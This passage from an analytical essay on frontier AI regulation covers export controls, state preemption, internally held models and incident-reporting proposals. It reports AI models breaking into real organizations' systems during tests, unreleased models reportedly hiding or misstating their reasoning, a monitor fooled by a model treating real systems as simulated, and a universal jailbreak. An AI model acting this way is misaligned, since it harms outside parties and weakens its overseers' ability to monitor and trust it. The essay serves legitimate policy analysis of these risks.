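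The FDA had tried something similar when it used drug law to stop e-cigarettes at the border, and it lost in court. After *Loper Bright*, Commerce would also have had to explain why a judge should accept a reading that contradicted its long-standing one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the courts had much chance to settle the question.

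Commerce lifted the controls in stages, first allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 on June 26, then removing the remaining controls on June 30. Access began returning the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists what Anthropic promised in return, including early government access to future models and rapid sharing of information about jailbreaks. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

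The government got some useful safety commitments in less than three weeks, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. But everyone lost access, including American companies using the models for defense, and the ban initially covered some of the researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem. The exact terms of the settlement are still secret. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no specific criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing.

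### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, though not formally. He makes the full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the progressive think tank where he works. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. Conner thinks no company could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

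Critics of regulation largely agree with this description. R Street, Thierer's think tank, calls the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" in *The Fable Fiasco*. Their agreement is good evidence that the change was real, though these critics want different remedies. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

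"Licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated two leading companies that summer, but it makes the system sound somewhat more orderly than it was. With an ordinary license, a company can read the requirements, apply, and appeal a refusal. Here the government could refuse permission without having published any requirements, and it did not have to treat similar models alike. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon at the time over a separate blacklisting, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the letter was a safety measure or part of that dispute.

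Before June, companies could release frontier models without federal review because federal law had never covered them, not because it deliberately excluded them. The government then went from no compulsory control to a worldwide shutdown in one evening because it had no intermediate powers, such as ordering a test or a short delay. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly stop it. This may be right about the law, but an unlawful control can still work if companies comply before a court rules.

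### State laws and the proposals to override them

California has the best-known state law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

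SB 53 lets California fine a company that breaks its own plan, but it does not let the state stop a release. The law mainly produces information, which regulators lacked in most of the historical cases.

Congress has considered several ways to preempt, or block, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this provision. Later proposals have offered more in return for preemption.

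| Proposal | State laws it would block | Duration | New federal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years | None |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Public safety plans, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unclear extent | Unknown | A duty to design against catastrophic risks |

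The 2025 moratorium would have removed oversight without replacing it, because the general laws Thierer relies on don't require developers to look for catastrophic risks in advance.

The draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would replace much of the state law it blocks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish plans much like those California requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

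Some state laws that the draft would preempt have no close equivalent in it. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. States also could not add new rules on development for three years, even if a new danger appeared. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads an AI safety group, said the draft would turn a floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling".

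It may also be hard to tell which laws the draft would block, since it would spare rules on the use or deployment of AI. Suppose a state required companies to test children's chatbots before selling them. The state would call this a rule about deployment, but a company that had to retrain its model to pass the test could call it a rule about development. A court might take much of the three years to decide between them.

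The end date is still a safeguard, though Congress could extend the ban as part of a larger bill, as it did with spaceflight.

The Senate draft might create stronger oversight than any state has. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the government could stop the release of certain unsafe models, and that developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would openly give the government roughly the power it improvised in June, subject to judicial review. But by mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. If companies tested their own models and the government rarely looked at the results, the bill could replace working state laws with a federal power that nobody used.

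### Models that companies keep to themselves

A rule that applies only after release can miss a company's most powerful models entirely. This hardly matters for most products, such as e-cigarettes, which don't harm anyone while they are in a warehouse. But an AI agent can act on the outside world while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, while in a testing environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

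Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for Axios in November, that companies now hold back models far stronger than the ones they sell. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some thought companies should stop training new ones. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

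The sources were anonymous, but public evidence supports part of what they said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Existing and proposed rules treat these models very differently:

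| Rule | Models on the market | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Disputed |
| US voluntary framework | Covered if they pass a secret threshold and the developer agrees | Covered only if the developer offers access |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Covered two models for 18 days | Restricted foreign employees' access to the same two models |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Covered |
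| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Would be covered | Would be covered |
| Senate draft | Government could block release | Unclear |

The EU's position is unclear because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to protect scientific work, but a company that uses its best model to develop the next one could claim the same exemption. An explanatory passage in the act exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the statement about systemic risk, since such passages guide the reading of a law but don't create duties by themselves.

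高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which are finished products, and not for the models inside them. A developer could therefore argue both that its model was not on the market and that nothing reportable had happened.

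California avoided most of this problem by basing its law on training instead of release. A large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state depends on the company's own assessment and has no power to inspect the model. Even so, this is more than the federal government can demand under its voluntary framework. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would also make developers explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally escapes oversight.

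Stricter rules on release could widen the gap by giving companies another reason to keep their best models internal. Some of Mills's sources favored keeping them internal and offering outsiders products for science, mathematics and business. Similarly, under the FDA's old policy, laboratories could usually avoid review by selling test results instead of test kits. The EU's explanatory passage partly covers this case, since a model that is essential to a service for others doesn't count as purely internal. American law has no general equivalent, so a company could sell a model's discoveries for years without offering the model to anyone.

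## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and how an exclusion could be written to close

When the ARC Prize Foundation released a test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading AI models scored under 1%. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, and people could solve all of them. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

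None of the historical cases moved that fast. Credit default swaps took three years to grow ninefold, and the FDA took more than five years after losing *Sottera* to finish its e-cigarette rule. AI development may also be speeding up. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and their developers, found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

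But a test score measures what a model can do, while the figures for swaps and e-cigarettes measured how much people used them. AI could spread through banks and hospitals much more slowly than its scores rise. Oversight can also be quick, as when the OCC published its framework for examiners less than seven months after the exclusion. An agency that works through guidance can probably keep up for a while, but an agency probably can't if it needs a new statute or a formal rule that somebody will challenge in court.

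### Few developers and shared models

Companies that develop frontier AI should be easier to find than laboratories or e-cigarette makers were. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were the four participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside leading developers. The FDA had to guess how many laboratories ran their own tests, and it received applications for millions of e-cigarette products.

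An industry with few companies can still be hard to regulate. Fewer than a dozen dealers dominated over-the-counter derivatives, and they had little trouble organizing against Born. Frontier developers also have thousands of business customers, who might join them in opposing a rule that interrupts the service they use.

Concentration creates another danger if many institutions rely on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) analyzes this danger mathematically. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote the paper in their own names, define the expected harm from one AI agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", or how much it can affect. They then consider many agents that use one foundation model.

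Suppose 20 banks each use an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail in the same year is practically zero. If all the failures come from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 20 agents fail together. The average number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases, so a supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no difference.

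AIG made a similar mistake when it treated large pools of mortgages as safe, although a nationwide fall in house prices would hit all of them. Real banks would not be quite as exposed as those in the example, because they use different safeguards and give their agents different powers. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their numbers as illustrative. The shared model is still a good reason for some authority to look across banks and industries, since a hospital regulator and a bank regulator could each see only part of the same problem.

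### Models that can and cannot be withdrawn

The June export controls showed that a company can shut off a hosted model, one that runs on computers it controls, in a single evening. None of the older products could be withdrawn so quickly. Interest-rate swaps can last for decades, and the FDA can't retrieve e-cigarettes that have already been sold. A mistaken exclusion is therefore easier to correct for hosted AI, at least until so many firms depend on a model that shutting it off would itself cause serious harm.

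Unlike hosted models, open models can't be withdrawn after release, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. An exclusion for open models therefore needs a decision point before release, since a later review could change little except what happens to the next model. Open models also limit what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve. If they match it within a year of its release, withdrawing it gives the authorities at most a year before the same capabilities are openly available.

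Harms that arrive without gradual warning are the hardest to plan for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Regulators could then learn a lot about one generation of models and still be wrong about the next. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention if the harm is irreversible. That follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer can't intercept such an action in time, so its practical importance depends on how many dangerous actions fit the assumption. A payment that a bank can hold for an hour doesn't fit, because a reviewer could stop it during that hour.

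The derivatives exclusion shows that early warnings may not help. It remained in place after the GAO's 1994 report, the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management and Enron's bankruptcy. There were also warnings about AI in 2026, and outsiders learned of most of them because companies chose to publish them.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Claude's task in the tests was to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

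In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic could reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

This first account was incomplete and too reassuring. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers do not intend. In September it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment, recklessness and a bias in their reasoning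 toward treating real systems as simulated.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic also gave Congress the more reassuring account, that the incidents were best understood as a result of the setup mistake. Anthropic later backed away from that claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the letter could have been handled better. The company may simply have published before it had finished investigating, but the episode is a good argument for letting a regulator see the underlying records.

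The incidents also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's own checks. The company acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the malicious package, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Other monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.

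The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident with one of the same models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, compared with 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about 0.004%. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's figure covers several models and many kinds of test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, but it does show that a count of incidents can be misleading on its own.

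In October, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, this reassurance weakens as they improve.

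In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic had written that threshold and recently revised it.

METR gained access to more of the evidence over time, but outsiders saw less of it. For the October review, METR relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions, though it could have vetoed publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company did so to avoid helping competitors, which is a fair reason to withhold evidence from the public but a poor reason to withhold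 it from a government.

Anthropic has a better record than derivatives dealers had before 2008. It published unflattering findings and gave critics access, and six METR staff now have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But all of this depends on the company's consent. How much the authorities learn also varies by developer, and a developer that looks less carefully for risks may seem safer.

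### How much time there may be

Some researchers think there is more time than the test scores suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, for example, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Two of the three made a similar argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

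They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This is evidence against assuming that every ability improves as fast as benchmark scores, though a test of agents from mid-2026 may soon be out of date.

If they are right, waiting is easier to defend for harms that come through adoption. If a bank needs three years to put AI agents in charge of payments, its supervisor has three years to learn how the agents fail. In the meantime, Kapoor and colleagues want better measurements of AI progress, reformed institutions and much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

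Their argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on adoption. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, before any customer had to reorganize. Slow organizational change also delays regulators, who took 12 years to carry out the 2010 derivatives law. The time available is the time before serious harm minus the time needed to build oversight, and human slowness lengthens both.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

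In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered more than 100 companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation, a technology that still lacked its own safety standard. The order covered automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been on within 30 seconds of it. They had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them, and failing to report a crash could bring fines of almost $23,000 a day.

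NHTSA could ask how automated cars were crashing without going to Congress or writing a formal rule, because it already had the power to demand information about possible safety defects. It also didn't have to decide first how those cars should drive.

The reports proved useful. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The duty to report also made it risky to hide what happened in a crash. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its report and later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

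The totals were much harder to use. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them were Teslas. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often learn of a crash only if the owner complains. If two fleets each have 1,000 crashes, a manufacturer that learns of 90% will report 900 and one that learns of 10% will report 100, even if their cars are equally safe. NHTSA also did not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles had driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

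Companies could keep some details from the public as confidential business information. In 2025 NHTSA began investigating why some of Tesla's reports had arrived months late. The agency loosened the order that June, giving companies five days to report serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. This reduced the paperwork but made later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Four years of reports had not by themselves led to a federal standard for automated driving.

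An AI version of NHTSA's reporting requirement could make developers report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, evades its monitors or takes another unapproved action that affects outsiders. It would have to cover testing and internal use, where the known incidents happened. Developers would also have to report how many runs they had searched and how, which would give regulators the denominator NHTSA lacked for calculating incident rates.

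Developers would need a duty to search for incidents as well as report the ones they learn of. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so even a one-day deadline that began at discovery would have produced a report seven months late. Without a duty to search, the rule would punish the most careful companies, since a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report.

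Reporting during the derivatives exclusion could have shown the CFTC that AIG was selling protection on a huge scale without hedging it. The reports would have needed to identify what each swap insured, because AIG's disastrous mortgage swaps were a small part of the protection it sold. The FDA could have used a simple list of laboratory tests to find the ones that biotin distorted.

Even a modest filing can be more informative than a survey. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examined large American money managers' regulatory filings and found that only 24 of the 75 managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. The paper also cites a finding that 88% of finance professionals lack a working governance framework for agentic AI, but that figure comes from a LinkedIn poll with self-selected respondents.

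The most serious objection is that reporting may be too slow as a first step. Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this makes little sense if, as Amodei also believed, powerful AI was one or two years away. This is a strong objection to reporting alone, but it is weaker if the same law specifies what happens when the reports are bad or time runs out.

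### An end date with a default

An end date does little unless the law also specifies what happens if nobody acts. The CFTC's authorization lapsed in 2005 without affecting its powers, whereas Congress had to keep renewing the spaceflight ban to stop the FAA from regaining its powers.

Suppose Congress had written the derivatives exclusion to expire after five years, in December 2005. If the old law had then returned in full, many swaps would have become illegal contracts overnight. Nobody would have believed Congress would let that happen, and it would almost certainly have renewed the exclusion. Congress could much more easily have let the exclusion expire if something milder had replaced it, such as registration, reporting and the return of the CFTC's power to write further rules.

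Even that might have come too late for AIG, which was about to stop taking on new mortgage risk, because new margin rules usually spare existing contracts. The market was still far smaller than it became, however. A three-year limit would have come before most of the growth, but officials would have had to decide before the Bank for International Settlements had published any figures on credit default swaps. Reporting and an end date therefore work better together, because the reports can justify an earlier date.

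A reasonable default for the April bank guidance would be to apply its general principles to generative and agentic AI after, say, 18 months unless the agencies publish something better. Banks would know in advance that, at worst, they would face guidance that already allows for urgent uses and for models nobody can fully explain. But agencies might let a poor default take effect because writing a good rule is harder, and companies might delay useful projects until they knew which rules would apply.

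### Triggers based on size

A size trigger ends the exclusion for a product once enough people depend on it. The FDA's restraint over laboratory tests made the most sense for a hospital running a few tests for its own patients. If the exclusion had ended for any test that a laboratory ran more than, say, 10,000 times a year, the FDA would have reviewed national laboratory companies' tests while most hospital tests for rare diseases stayed exempt. A sales trigger for e-cigarettes could have led the FDA to review Juul among the first products, instead of leaving the agency to face millions of applications at once.

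A threshold has to measure the danger. A compute threshold catches models that took a lot of compute to train, but it doesn't measure how many banks use them. For a shared model, a better trigger might be the number of critical institutions that rely on it, or the value of the payments its agents can make without approval.

If officials check a trigger too rarely, they can miss fast growth. A product that doubles its users every three months will have 16 times as many after a year, so an annual count could find it far above the limit. Firms can also split a product into several smaller ones to stay below the limit. A trigger also makes growth more expensive, which may protect large companies from smaller rivals if the new duties cost everyone the same amount. And it doesn't cover a model that is dangerous before anyone has bought it, so it needs a second rule based on what a model can do.

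### Duties that apply in the meantime

Interim duties set minimum requirements while officials work out the details. Under a rule that sellers of credit default swaps put up 5% of the amount insured, AIG would have needed $3.9 billion for its $78 billion of mortgage-related swaps. That would not have saved the company, because buyers had demanded $33.9 billion in collateral by September 16, 2008. But AIG might have sold much less protection if it had needed to put up billions of dollars first.

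An obvious interim duty for AI developers is to keep dangerous tests away from real systems. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A duty to prevent harm to outsiders, monitor the test as it runs and notify anyone affected would leave more room for judgment than a flat ban on internet access. A ban would be too rigid, because some tests need realistic conditions, and the British institute had turned access on deliberately.

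A general duty's room for judgment is also its main drawback, since companies can't be sure what the duty requires and regulators may enforce it only after something goes wrong. More specific duties can cause harm too. For example, Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how much institutions depend on any single foundation model, which would make simultaneous failures less likely but could also push some banks from a safer model to a worse one.

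### A named agency

Congress could have prevented the dispute over laboratory tests by adding one sentence in 1976 that confirmed the FDA's authority over them and let the agency wait to use it. The FDA could then have left most laboratories alone for decades without weakening its legal position. The government's improvised export controls on Anthropic show the same lack of confirmed authority in AI.

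Outside evaluators can't fill this role on their own. Amodei has compared embedding METR's staff in AI companies to the way bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection matters most, because a bank can't remove its supervisors after a bad report, and more staff and greater independence wouldn't by themselves give METR that protection.

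Government testers can have the same problem. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. An agency with clear power could have required access to that version before release.

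A named agency may still lack the competence to supervise, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with AIG. Congress would have to pay for staff who can understand a developer's records, and those people can earn much more at the companies they would inspect. A single agency may also miss what a bank or hospital regulator would notice, but those regulators could keep their own powers while the named agency takes responsibility for the models their industries all depend on.

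### Preemption only with a substitute

A federal law that overrides state rules should put something comparable in their place. Congress had a good reason to override state gambling laws for swaps in 2000, because a court might otherwise have voided the contracts. But it could have made the protection conditional, for example by covering only swaps whose dealers had registered and reported them to the CFTC. Dealers would then have had a strong reason to give regulators the information they lacked in 2008.

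States can also contribute information when federal oversight is absent. New York's review of laboratory tests gave the FDA some of its best evidence, and the FDA would have known even less if Congress had blocked state rules on such tests.

If a federal law blocks state rules on the day it passes, but the agency needs years to write replacements, the law creates a new exclusion for those years. Congress could avoid this by having preemption begin only when the federal duties take effect. Companies would have to follow several state laws for longer, which would burden smaller developers, and a slow agency could prolong this. But companies would also have a reason to want the federal rules finished.

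The same test applies to proposals from the industry. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that included some useful federal provisions but would have preempted a significant amount of state law. He doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Congress could narrow the gap in the Obernolte-Trahan draft by keeping a state's frontier safety law in force until the developers it covers have published their federal safety plans and passed a first audit.
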